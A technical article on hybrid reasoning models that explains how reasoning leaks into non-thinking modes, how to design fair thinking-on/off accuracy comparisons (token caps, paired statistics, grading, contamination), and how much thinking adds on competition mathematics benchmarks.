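The 24-point difference can't be attributed to leakage alone. The hybrid was trained on only about 36,000 short answers, compared with 80,000 for the short-answer version, so it had less training in answering briefly. It may also have learned some mathematics from the long solutions, which would help even in a short answer. The short-answer version is also fairly weak for a model of its size answering in a few hundred tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 75.4% with an average of 641 tokens. Still, the experiment shows that adding thinking examples to the training data can produce a non-thinking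 mode that reasons at length.

The paper also reports AIME 2024 results for the hybrid, but they conflict. One table gives 5% with thinking off, and another gives 23.3% for what appears to be the same model. The MATH500 results are more reliable.

### Four ways to reduce leakage

Wang and colleagues then varied four training choices to see which ones shorten non-thinking responses, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the Qwen results on MATH500 with thinking off. The last three rows all use 80,000 examples.

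| Change in training | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From 20,000 to 140,000 examples | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| From the same questions in both modes to different questions | 1,086 → 885 | 63.2% → 56.1% |
| From roughly equal shares to twice as many non-thinking examples | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| From one mixed phase to two phases | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |

More data had the clearest benefit, making responses much shorter and raising accuracy slightly. In the two-phase version, the model trains on thinking examples alone and then on the mixture, which is roughly the order Qwen used for Qwen3. The team suggests that long reasoning examples dominate the training signal when the model trains on everything together, so it has trouble learning to be brief. If the model has already learned how to reason, it only has to learn when to do so in the second phase.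 The team did not test this explanation directly.

According to the paper's summary, these changes preserve accuracy, but its tables are less favourable. Using different questions for the two modes lowered accuracy by 7 points at 80,000 examples, and training in two phases lowered it by 11. At 40,000 examples, the two-phase version scored 43.5% with thinking off, compared with 62.1% for the mixed version. Accuracy on MATH500 with thinking on barely changed in any of these cases. Two hybrids can therefore be equally accurate with thinking on but have very different on/off gaps, because one leaks less than the other.

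The accuracy gap nearly disappeared with enough data. At 140,000 examples, the two-phase model scored 63.6% with an average of 586 tokens, and the one-phase model scored 63.9% with 776. The team recommends this larger two-phase version. It uses each question in both modes, because using separate questions for each mode would have made the dataset smaller. It produced 522 "wait"-type words, compared with 5,917 for the mixed model trained on 80,000 examples.

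Not every result carried over to the Llama model. Separating the questions made little difference there. At 40,000 examples, it reduced the average length from 1,118 tokens to 1,097.

### What short answers cost the thinking mode

Increasing the share of non-thinking examples appears to offer the best tradeoff in the table because it shortened responses without lowering accuracy, but thinking-mode accuracy fell on harder problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 31.3% in thinking mode when trained on two thinking examples for every non-thinking one, and 20.6% when trained on one thinking example for every four non-thinking ones. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 80,000 examples, so the drop could be due either to the added non-thinking examples or to the removal of about 37,000 thinking examples.

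Cao and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of thinking examples fixed. Their benchmark, Fusion Bench, combines 1,500 long solutions from OpenMathReasoning with between 375 and 6,000 short GSM8K solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B on seven ratios of long to short solutions in three orders (long first, short first, or interleaved), and ran each combination three times. They tested thinking mode on 375 OpenMathReasoning problems and non-thinking mode on 375 GSM8K problems.

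Averaged over the three orders, thinking accuracy fell from 22.4% with the fewest short answers to 19.9% with the most. Non-thinking accuracy rose from 68.5% to 70.1%, though not steadily. Across all the runs, the two accuracies had a correlation of −0.58. On the fitted line, each extra point of non-thinking accuracy went with a loss of about 0.9 points of thinking accuracy, but the line explains only about a third of the variation, so this ratio is unreliable.

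These effects are small, since a difference of 2.5 points is about nine problems out of 375. Qwen3-4B was also already a hybrid model, and the team adjusted it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The results therefore show the effect of slightly changing an existing hybrid. Thinking responses were also capped at 5,120 tokens, which is tight for problems with solutions this long, and truncation probably explains much of the low thinking accuracy. Still, the direction agrees with Qwen's own measurements on Qwen3-32B, where adding the non-thinking mode slightly lowered the AIME score.

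The order of the examples mattered little on average. Interleaving them gave 20.8% in thinking mode and 69.5% in non-thinking mode, and putting the thinking examples first gave 20.2% and 68.7%. This is consistent with the two-phase result, because the second phase of that design contains both kinds of examples, whereas Fusion Bench's thinking-first order ends with only short answers.

### Separate weights for each mode

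If the two modes compete for the same weights, one remedy is to give each mode some weights of its own, as *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result for each token. Path-Lock Expert keeps one attention part per layer but makes two copies of the feed-forward part, one for thinking and one for non-thinking. The latest /think or /no_think command in the prompt determines which copy the model uses in every layer for the whole response.

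During training, each thinking or non-thinking example changes the shared parts and only the copy for its own mode. The finished model has about 1.67 times as many parameters as the original but uses no more computation per token, because only one copy is active at a time.

The training set had 27,000 examples for each mode. Qwen3-235B wrote the short answers with its own thinking turned off. The team kept an answer only if it was correct, fell within a length limit and contained no "wait"-type words. It then trained two models from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on this data, one with the new design and one ordinary network. On AIME 2024 they scored as follows:

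| | Ordinary network | Path-Lock Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, thinking on | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| Accuracy, thinking off | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Average tokens, thinking off | 8,665 | 4,101 |
| "Wait"-type words per answer, thinking off | 6.01 | 0.35 |

Here the non-thinking responses became both shorter and more accurate, which none of the changes to the data achieved on a competition exam. On MATH500, the new design shortened responses from 1,040 tokens to 702 but lowered accuracy by about one point.

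The paper reports an even larger improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, from 3.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2024, but that comparison is harder to trust. The ordinary network's MATH500 accuracy and length match, to two decimal places, those of a model in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that was trained on a different dataset. If they are the same model, better training data could account for some of the gain.

Separate weights still leave a good deal of leakage, and the amount depends on the starting model. With thinking off, Path-Lock Expert averaged 1,329 tokens on AIME 2024 when it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4,101 from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 5,597 from the hybrid Qwen3-4B. An average of 4,101 tokens is far longer than a direct answer. The team suspects that models with more reasoning training retain a tendency to reason at length in their attention weights, which both modes share.

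### Reasoning that resumes by itself

Models with no trained off mode leak too, so mixing two kinds of examples can't be the only cause. In *When to Continue Thinking*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) started reasoning models' replies with a sentence such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." Their main experiments use models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Nobody had trained these models to treat such a sentence as a switch.

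The models often started reasoning again anyway, and did so most on the hardest test:

| Test set | Responses that resumed reasoning |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 22.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 19.7% |
| MATH500 | 9.4% |

This pattern makes the effect of thinking harder to measure, because reasoning leaks most on difficult problems, where it should help most.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the resumed reasoning helped by giving the model 256 attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. After the "finished" sentence, the model solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems. When the team removed the responses that had resumed reasoning, that fell to 46.7%, though part of the drop came from having fewer attempts. With a single attempt, the "finished" sentence lowered the AIME score by 16.9 points compared with normal reasoning, so the model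 didn't resume reliably enough to make up for the missing block.

The team then used reinforcement learning to make the behaviour more selective. Every training response started with the "finished" sentence. Correct answers earned a reward, which was reduced for long responses only once accuracy within a group of responses had reached a set threshold. The 7B model learned to resume reasoning in 81.5% of its responses on AIME and in only 0.3% on GSM8K. Its AIME score after the "finished" sentence rose from 27.7% to 58.1%, and its average AIME response grew from 3,546 tokens to 11,281. In effect, the team had turned leakage into a form of adaptive thinking, and an evaluator could now infer almost nothing from the "finished" sentence about whether the model would reason.

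### Qwen's separate Instruct and Thinking models

The research on hybrids suggests a plausible motive for Qwen's switch to separate Instruct and Thinking models in July 2025, labeled 2507 for the year and month. Fusion had slightly lowered Qwen3-32B's scores in hard mathematics and coding, and a model with only one mode doesn't need fusion.

The split did not produce a model that answers hard mathematics problems directly. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 writes thousands of tokens on AIME problems, including doubts and abandoned attempts. It also scored nearly 30 points higher than the first version of Qwen3 did with thinking off. *Path-Lock Expert* has figures for both 4B models:

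| Test set | Hybrid Qwen3-4B, thinking off | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3%, 12,506 tokens | 63.3%, 9,932 tokens |
| MATH500 | 82.6%, 1,583 tokens | 94.5%, 1,813 tokens |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 47.0%, 2,679 tokens | 42.3%, 445 tokens |

The Instruct model gives fairly short answers to the science questions, but on AIME it writes almost as much as a model in thinking mode. "Instruct" here means that the response has no thinking block, but the visible answer can still include working of any length. According to *Path-Lock Expert*, the long working is inherited from the hybrid model on which Qwen based the Instruct version. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could have the same effect, since it would favour long visible working whenever that leads to more correct answers.

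Marie attributes the high AIME scores of such models to this hidden reasoning. Length seems to be only part of the explanation, because the table shows that the hybrid wrote more than the Instruct model on AIME but scored 40 points lower. The content must matter too. The Instruct model's answers averaged about 2.1 "wait"-type words, compared with 0.17 for the hybrid, so the Instruct model seems to have spent more of its tokens checking and revising.

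The hybrid's average response length is uncertain. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* gives an average of 4,636 tokens for Qwen3-4B on the same exam with thinking off, little more than a third of the figure in *Path-Lock Expert*. Its average with thinking on is also lower, at 11,596 tokens compared with 16,466. A lower token cap would explain both differences, because a few responses that never reach an answer can greatly raise the average when the cap is high.

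An Instruct model is therefore a poor stand-in for "thinking off" because it has different weights from the Thinking model and reasons at length on hard problems. Other companies' models have the same problem. Marie tested several recent Instruct models, including Ministral 3 and OLMo 3, with a new prompt for AIME problems and a range of token limits. Many needed substantial visible reasoning to solve the problems, and the amount varied widely between models.

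Qwen restored the toggle in Qwen3.5, but reasoning still leaked into the non-thinking mode. Qwen3.5-9B's responses on AIME 2025 with thinking off were longer on average than Qwen3-8B's responses on AIME 2024 with thinking on.

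## How to compare accuracy with thinking on and off

An on/off comparison tests one model on the same problems in both modes. The difference in accuracy measures the toggle's effect only if nothing else changes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B this way. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode, with the same weights, prompt, sampling settings, grader and token cap of 32,768.

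On the strongest closed models, which have no off setting, an evaluator can only compare more reasoning with less.

### The procedure

| Step | Common error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Use one set of weights | Comparing separate Instruct and Thinking models | Not in the scores at all, only in the model names |
| Check that the toggle works | The provider ignores the setting | Accuracy and token counts are about the same in both modes |
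| Use the same problems and prompt | Only one mode gets a chain-of-thought prompt | Visible answers in that mode are unusually long |
| Collect several responses per problem | Relying on a single run | A repeat run moves the score by several points |
| Set a cap that neither mode reaches often | Copying a cap from a non-thinking test | Many thinking responses end exactly at the cap, without an answer |
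| Use the same grader | The software misreads one mode's answer format | Responses contain the right answer but score zero |
| Report tokens beside accuracy | Overlooking leakage | The gap is small, and non-thinking responses run to thousands of tokens |

Checking that the toggle works catches real failures. Althoubi describes an earlier attempt by another researcher, Bahuguna, in which a hosting provider accepted the thinking setting but ignored it. The output was identical with thinking on or off, so anyone who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that thinking doesn't help.

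Both modes should also run on the same machines and software. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). On AIME 2024, one 1.5B model's score varied by up to 8 points between clusters, and a 7B model's by up to 6. When they changed the evaluation software, one model stayed at 26.6% and another fell from 22.2% to 17.7%, though a drop that large over three runs could be chance.

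Sampling settings are harder to choose. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on new mathematics competitions, uses the settings the provider recommends. If a provider recommends different settings for the two modes, using them shows how the modes compare in normal use, but the toggle is then no longer the only change. Althoubi uses identical settings for both modes, which isolates the toggle but may suit one mode better than the other.

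A null test can reveal faults that these checks miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. For a reasoning toggle, an evaluator could run non-thinking mode twice and analyse the second run as if thinking were on. A clear "gain" would mean something in the pipeline is wrong.

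Token counts should be reported beside every score because models can do very different amounts of reasoning with thinking "off". Marie argues that accuracy alone is increasingly misleading on tests like AIME. The prompt can also increase how much a model reasons with thinking off. For its AIME benchmark, now archived, the evaluation company Vals AI told every model to "reason step by step", which encourages a model to write out its working in the visible answer.

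### Truncated responses

Truncation mostly hurts accuracy with thinking on, because those responses are longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, says the usual mistake is using a token cap that was large enough for a model without extended reasoning. The guide recommends counting the responses that hit the cap before trusting any score, and rerunning the test with a higher cap if a meaningful share did.

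*DiffAdapt* (2025) chose its caps by first running each model with a generous limit, such as 32,000 tokens, and then setting the cap near the longest response. For Qwen3-4B, the cap was 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. In an on/off comparison, the mode with longer responses should determine the cap for both. If the longest responses are cut off at the initial limit, that limit was too low.

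Dropping the truncated responses instead of marking them wrong creates the opposite error. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports an accuracy of 73.2% for a set of reasoning responses on AIME 2024. Removing every response over 12,000 words, which was 29.9% of them, raised the accuracy of the rest to 80.6%, since the long responses were wrong more often. Now suppose that a cap had cut those long responses off:

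Drop them: 80.6%
Count them as wrong: 0.701 × 80.6% = 56.5%
Let them finish: 73.2%

In this case, dropping truncated responses overstates accuracy by 7 percentage points, and counting them as wrong understates it by 17. An evaluator who can't raise the token limit can report a range by counting all truncated responses first as wrong and then as right, which here gives 56.5% to 86.4%.

Truncation can turn a gain from thinking into a loss, as it did for Qwen3-8B with a cap of 256 tokens. *Broken Chains* (2026) found a similar effect on AIME problems, where a Gemini model scored 67% with no reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning. The paper suggests that an incomplete chain of reasoning can lead some models to wrong answers. If so, forcing a model to answer when it runs out of tokens doesn't fully correct the score.

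Turning thinking off can help a model complete more of its answers, but in an on/off comparison it would remove one of the two modes. In *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about history, GLM-5.1 completed only about 23% of its answers with thinking on and about 95% after the researchers turned it off. That change was reasonable for the study's question.

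### Sampling noise and the choice of problems

A score can be off because the model happened to do well or badly on that run, or because the test happened to contain problems that suited it. Repeating the test reduces only the first source of error.

Let x be the probability that the model solves a particular problem in one mode. It varies from problem to problem. A single response scores 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so its variance is x(1 − x). For n problems with K responses each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of the score into two parts:

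variance of the score = [Var(x) + average of x(1 − x) / K] / n

Var(x) measures how much the problems differ in difficulty for the model. The other term is sampling noise, which shrinks as K grows. With one response per problem, the two terms inside the brackets add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. For a model at 60% on 30 AIME problems:

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) = 0.089, or about 9 points

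A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 42% to 78%.

To see what repetition does, suppose that the model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its average is still 60%. Var(x) is then 0.09, and the average of x(1 − x) is 0.15. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Responses per problem | For these 30 problems | For new problems of the same kind |
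|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

Collecting four times as many responses halves the error for the same 30 problems. The error for new problems never falls below 5.5 points, however often the model answers, and only adding more problems can lower that limit. The middle column applies to claims about AIME 2025 itself, and the last column applies to claims about competition mathematics in general.

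*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) collected 128 responses to each AIME 2024 problem and divided them into 16 runs, each with eight responses per problem. The runs' scores averaged 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The formula would give 2.9 points if all the problems were equally hard for the model. The lower figure implies that the problems varied a lot in difficulty, and working backwards from it gives an error of about 6 points for new problems. The standard deviation between runs therefore understates the uncertainty about the model's general ability by a factor of three.

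Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small models 20 times each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs on small tests. A standard deviation of 15 points is too high for AIME, because independent answers to 30 problems can't produce one above 9.1. The figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, which is how *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method, presents it. Either way, a single run is a poor basis for a comparison, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on a test as small as AIME.

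MathArena runs each model four times on each problem. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), its current protocol calculates confidence intervals as if all the answers were independent. If 60% of 120 answers are correct, this gives a standard error of 4.5 points. Miller warns against pooling answers this way because repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. The MathArena team reports that its formula did better in simulations than more complex alternatives. In the invented example, 4.5 points somewhat overstates the uncertainty about accuracy on these 30 problems and understates it for new ones.

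Lowering the temperature also makes repeated answers more alike, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn sampling noise that averaging would remove into differences between problems, which would remain.

### Comparing the modes problem by problem

A paired analysis calculates the difference between thinking on and off for each problem, then averages those differences. A hard problem is usually hard in both modes, so an exam with several hard problems lowers both scores but changes the difference between them much less. Treating the two scores as unrelated ignores this and makes the gain look more uncertain than it is.

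Here are two invented outcomes for 30 problems, with one response per problem in each mode:

| Result on a problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both modes | 11 | 13 |
| Correct only with thinking on | 10 | 8 |
| Correct only with thinking off | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong in both modes | 7 | 9 |

Both models score 70.0% with thinking on and 43.3% with thinking off, a gain of 26.7 points. The standard error of this gain is 12.3 points for either model in an unpaired calculation. It is 10.5 points for model A and 8.1 for model B in a paired calculation.

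A sign test uses only the problems that a model solved in one mode and not the other. If the toggle made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either mode, like a coin toss. Model A has 12 such problems, split 10 to 2. The probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is:

2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 158 / 4,096 = 0.039

For model B's split of 8 to 0, the p-value is 2 / 2⁸ = 0.008. The evidence is stronger for model B even though the two models' published scores would be identical, so evaluators should release results for each problem as well as the averages. Model A's result also passes the usual 5% threshold, but the 95% interval for its gain runs from about 6 to 47 points, so the test supports the conclusion that thinking helps but gives little information about how much.

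With several responses per problem, the shares of correct responses replace the ones and zeros. If a model solves a problem in 7 of 8 attempts with thinking on and 2 of 8 with it off, the difference is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625. The standard error of the gain is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. Two other methods avoid the assumption of a bell curve, which is doubtful with 30 problems:

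- A paired permutation test randomly swaps the "on" and "off" labels on each problem, many times over, and counts how often the shuffled gain is as large as the real one. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, use such a test to rank models.
- A bootstrap over problems draws a new set of problems at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gain each time. Althoubi keeps all the responses to a problem together when doing this.

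Pairing and repetition work best together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the smallest difference that would count as significant on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, for two models that score about 50%. This difference is 11 points with one unpaired run. Either pairing or averaging many responses lowers it to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. On MATH500, sampling noise was typically more than twice as large as the noise from the choice of problems, so extra responses are worthwhile there. These figures come from pairs of models with similar scores. If thinking helps greatly on some problems and not at all on others, the choice of problems would matter more.

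### Three ways to state a gain

The Qwen3-8B scores from Wang and colleagues' study of hybrid models show how much depends on the measure:

| Measure | Calculation | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, off and on | | 82.9% and 92.8% | 24.0% and 63.3% |
| Gain in percentage points | on − off | 9.9 | 39.3 |
| Ratio | on / off | 1.12 | 2.64 |
| Share of errors removed | (on − off) / (100 − off) | 58% | 52% |

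Thinking raised accuracy by four times as many percentage points on AIME as on MATH500, but it removed a slightly larger share of the errors on MATH500. The non-thinking mode already solved most of MATH500, so the largest possible gain there was 17.1 points, compared with 76 on AIME. Both gains are too large to be due to chance. Even with one response per problem and no pairing of results by problem, the standard errors of the gains would be about 2 points on MATH500 and 12 on AIME.

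Althoubi nearly published a misleading result of this kind about majority voting over eight responses. On MATH500, voting added 3.5 points for non-reasoning models and 1.1 for reasoning models, which looked like a threefold difference. But voting cut errors by almost exactly a quarter in both groups, so Althoubi withdrew the claim.

Ratios have a particular weakness on hard tests, where the non-thinking score may be close to zero. Suppose that a model solves 15 of 30 problems with thinking on:

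| Solved with thinking off | Percentage points | Ratio | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 43.3 | 7.5 | 46% |
| 1 of 30 | 46.7 | 15 | 48% |
| 0 of 30 | 50.0 | Undefined | 50% |

One lucky answer halves the ratio and hardly affects the other measures. The share of errors removed is similarly sensitive when scores are nearly perfect. On a 30-question test, going from 28 correct answers to 29 removes half of the errors, and going from 29 to 30 removes all of them.

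The share of errors removed is also a net figure. Model A got 17 problems wrong with thinking off. With thinking on, it solved ten of those but missed two it had solved before, so the net reduction is 8 out of 17, or 47%. Percentage points, reported with both raw scores, are the safest default because readers can work out the other two measures from them. The share of errors removed is more useful for comparing tests of different difficulty.

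### Grading errors

Grading errors can lower one mode's score more than the other's, because the two modes write their answers differently. If the software fails to recognize 5% of the correct answers in thinking mode only, a true score of 63% drops by about 3 points, and the measured gain from thinking drops by the same amount.

Graders differ in strictness. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of effort levels on AIME 2026, accepts only the last line of the form "Answer: N". If that line is malformed, the grader doesn't look for an earlier one. This keeps it from picking up an intermediate result, but it also means a model can fail because of a formatting slip. MathArena's software asks the model to restate a badly formatted answer. It also converts answers into mathematical expressions, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. A second language model then grades every answer, and a person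 reviews the fewer than 1% of cases where the two graders disagree.

The original version of MathArena also had a tool that flagged suspiciously short outputs and responses whose reasoning contained a correct answer that the grader hadn't extracted. For an on/off comparison, evaluators should count these flags separately for each mode. Althoubi likewise reports how often a model gave a readable answer, which lets readers distinguish format failures from mathematical mistakes.

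Using a language model as the grader adds uncertainty that the usual confidence intervals don't include. Messing (2026) shows in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that results depend on the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions, and that more test data doesn't remove this error. More data only narrows the intervals around a value that may be wrong. This matters little for AIME, where answers are whole numbers, but more for the descriptive answers in AMO-Bench.

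### Published problems and saturated tests

To look for signs that models had seen AIME 2024 in training, Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. New exams can also include problems similar to ones already online. The team found eight such problems in AIME 2025, most of them easy.

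A very short response can also be a sign of memorisation. In a preliminary run for *The Price of Thinking*, a Claude Sonnet model at low effort answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. Because the problems are different, this gap suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it.

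A model can recall a memorised answer without reasoning, so memorisation can hide part of the benefit of thinking. Suppose a model would score 20% with thinking off and 60% with it on, but has memorised a representative fifth of the problems and gets those right in both modes. Its scores become 36% and 68%. The gain shrinks from 40 points to 32, and the ratio from 3 to 1.9, while the share of errors removed stays at 50%. Partial memorisation could instead exaggerate the benefit, if a half-remembered method helps only when the model can reason through it. Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 scores are subject to this uncertainty because the exam was public before the model's release.

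The remedy is to test the model on an exam held after its training ended. This is easier with older open models. For example, Qwen released the original Qwen3 weights in 2025, so their training data can't include AIME 2026, held in February 2026.

Even a new exam can be too easy for a strong model. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. A problem that a model solves in both modes adds nothing to a paired comparison, so a 30-problem exam that is too easy may leave only one or two problems that can show a difference.

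The filtering used to build harder sets such as AMO-Bench can also distort the measured gap between the modes. MathArena built its Apex set from 12 competition problems that GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 all failed in four attempts each. If one of those models made its attempts with thinking on, the selection would have removed every problem that thinking had helped it solve, so comparing its two modes on Apex would underestimate the benefit of thinking.

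## How much accuracy thinking adds on hard mathematics

For open hybrid models of moderate size or larger, turning thinking on raises accuracy on most hard competition problems by roughly 45 to 75 percentage points. The gain is much smaller on easy problems, which these models already solve with thinking off, and on the very hardest problems, which they mostly fail either way. Most of the evidence comes from two reports by the models' developers, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* covers two open models released in April 2026, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion.

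### The published pairs

The table runs roughly from the easiest test to the hardest. For DeepSeek's models, "on" means High, the lower of two thinking settings.

| Test | Model | Date | Off | On | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | May 2025 | 91.2% | 98.0% | 6.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | May 2025 | 40.1% | 85.7% | 45.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | May 2025 | 24.7% | 81.5% | 56.8 |
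| HMMT February 2026 | V4-Flash | April 2026 | 40.8% | 91.9% | 51.1 |
| HMMT February 2026 | V4-Pro | April 2026 | 31.7% | 94.0% | 62.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | V4-Flash | April 2026 | 41.9% | 85.1% | 43.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench | V4-Pro | April 2026 | 35.3% | 88.0% | 52.7 |
| Apex Shortlist | V4-Flash | April 2026 | 9.3% | 72.1% | 62.8 |
| Apex Shortlist | V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.2% | 85.5% | 76.3 |
| Apex | V4-Flash | April 2026 | 1.0% | 19.1% | 18.1 |
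| Apex | V4-Pro | April 2026 | 0.4% | 27.4% | 27.0 |

HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a contest for strong high-school students. IMOAnswerBench contains Olympiad-level problems with short answers. MathArena built Apex Shortlist from 48 competition problems that at least one of the leading models in August 2025 failed to solve.

Neither developer lists token counts alongside these scores. In a separate test of Qwen3-8B by Wang and colleagues, thinking nearly tripled the length of the AIME 2024 responses and raised the score by 39 points. Qwen's own figures show a 47-point gain.

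Each developer also changed something besides the toggle. Qwen used the same cap of 38,912 tokens on AIME in both modes and averaged 64 responses per problem, but the sampling settings differed. In non-thinking mode, Qwen applied a presence penalty of 1.5, which makes a model less likely to reuse any token it has already written. Mathematical working often repeats the same symbols, so the penalty may have lowered the non-thinking scores somewhat.

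DeepSeek kept the temperature at 1.0 and asked the model to "reason step by step" in both modes, but it limited the context window, which holds the prompt and the whole response, to 8K tokens with thinking off, compared with 128K at High. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 12,800 tokens on AIME 2025 with thinking off, so a model that writes at similar length would often run out of room at 8K. Truncation might also explain why V4-Pro scored 9 points lower than the smaller V4-Flash on HMMT with thinking off, although it scored slightly higher with thinking on. Without truncation rates, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the larger window.

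Independent evaluators have tested V4-Pro mainly with thinking on. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that it averages 76.1% on final-answer competitions at Max, its highest setting. DeepSeek's own scores at Max are 95.2% on HMMT, 90.2% on Apex Shortlist and 38.3% on Apex. If MathArena's average weights these three tests and AIME 2026 equally, V4-Pro would need only about 81% on AIME to reach it. A model that scores 95% on HMMT should do much better than that on AIME, so MathArena probably measured lower scores than DeepSeek on at least one test. An error of a few points would matter little if thinking adds 50 points or more.

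Other developers often publish only the thinking score. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reports 96.4% on AIME 2026 and 92.7% on HMMT with thinking on, and Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has a single column of results for the model.

### From school problems to research questions

Thinking has little room to improve accuracy on school-level problems. Before any training in the thinking and non-thinking modes, the base version of Qwen3-235B scored 94.4% on GSM8K with four worked examples in the prompt, which left at most 5.6 points to gain. Qwen3-8B was about equally accurate on the same test with thinking on or off, once the token cap was large enough for the thinking responses to finish.

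MATH500 is harder, but the larger Qwen3 models solve around nine in ten of its problems with thinking off. Thinking makes a much larger difference on AIME. Qwen3-235B solved about a quarter of the AIME 2025 problems with thinking off and four fifths with it on, a difference of about 17 of the 30 problems.

Thinking also raises scores on AIME problems translated into other languages. Qwen tested Qwen3-235B on a version of AIME 2024 in 55 languages, and it scored 32.4% with thinking off and 80.8% with it on. Both scores are lower than in English, but the gain of 48.4 points is slightly larger. On PolyMath, a mathematics test in 18 languages, thinking raised the score from 27.0% to 54.7%.

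At Olympiad level, the gain from thinking depends heavily on which problems the test contains. Thinking raised V4-Pro's score by 76 percentage points on Apex Shortlist, or about 37 of its 48 problems, and by 27 points on Apex, or about three of only 12 problems. MathArena filtered Apex against the leading models of August 2025, before DeepSeek-V4 existed. The filter therefore did not directly remove problems that V4-Pro could solve by thinking, though it may have removed problems that suit thinking models in general.

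Direct comparisons on research-level mathematics are scarce. The closest one in DeepSeek's report uses Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, including mathematics. Thinking at the High setting raised V4-Pro's score from 7.7% to 34.5% and V4-Flash's from 8.1% to 29.4%. Because the exam also covers other subjects, these gains don't measure improvement on research mathematics specifically.

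FrontierMath would be a more direct test. Its current version has 338 original problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each. But the set-up that the research group Epoch AI describes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* would make a comparison between thinking on and off hard to interpret. Epoch AI invites the model to think out loud and tells it to explain its reasoning before submitting an answer. The model can also run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. With thinking off, it could therefore still reason at length in visible text and do much of the calculation in Python.

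### Where the gain is largest

The gain from thinking, in percentage points, can't exceed the thinking score or the share of problems that the non-thinking mode got wrong. A small gain can therefore mean that the problems were too easy or too hard. Qwen's results show both cases because they cover eight models of very different strength on the same tests. Each cell gives accuracy with thinking off, then on, with the gain in brackets.

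| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55.2 → 77.6 (22.4) | 3.4 → 10.7 (7.3) | 2.6 → 15.1 (12.5) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.0 → 93.4 (20.4) | 13.4 → 48.3 (34.9) | 9.8 → 36.8 (27.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.8 → 97.0 (12.2) | 25.0 → 73.8 (48.8) | 19.1 → 65.6 (46.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.4 → 97.4 (10.0) | 29.1 → 76.0 (46.9) | 20.9 → 67.3 (46.4) |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0 → 96.8 (6.8) | 31.7 → 79.3 (47.6) | 23.3 → 70.4 (47.1) |
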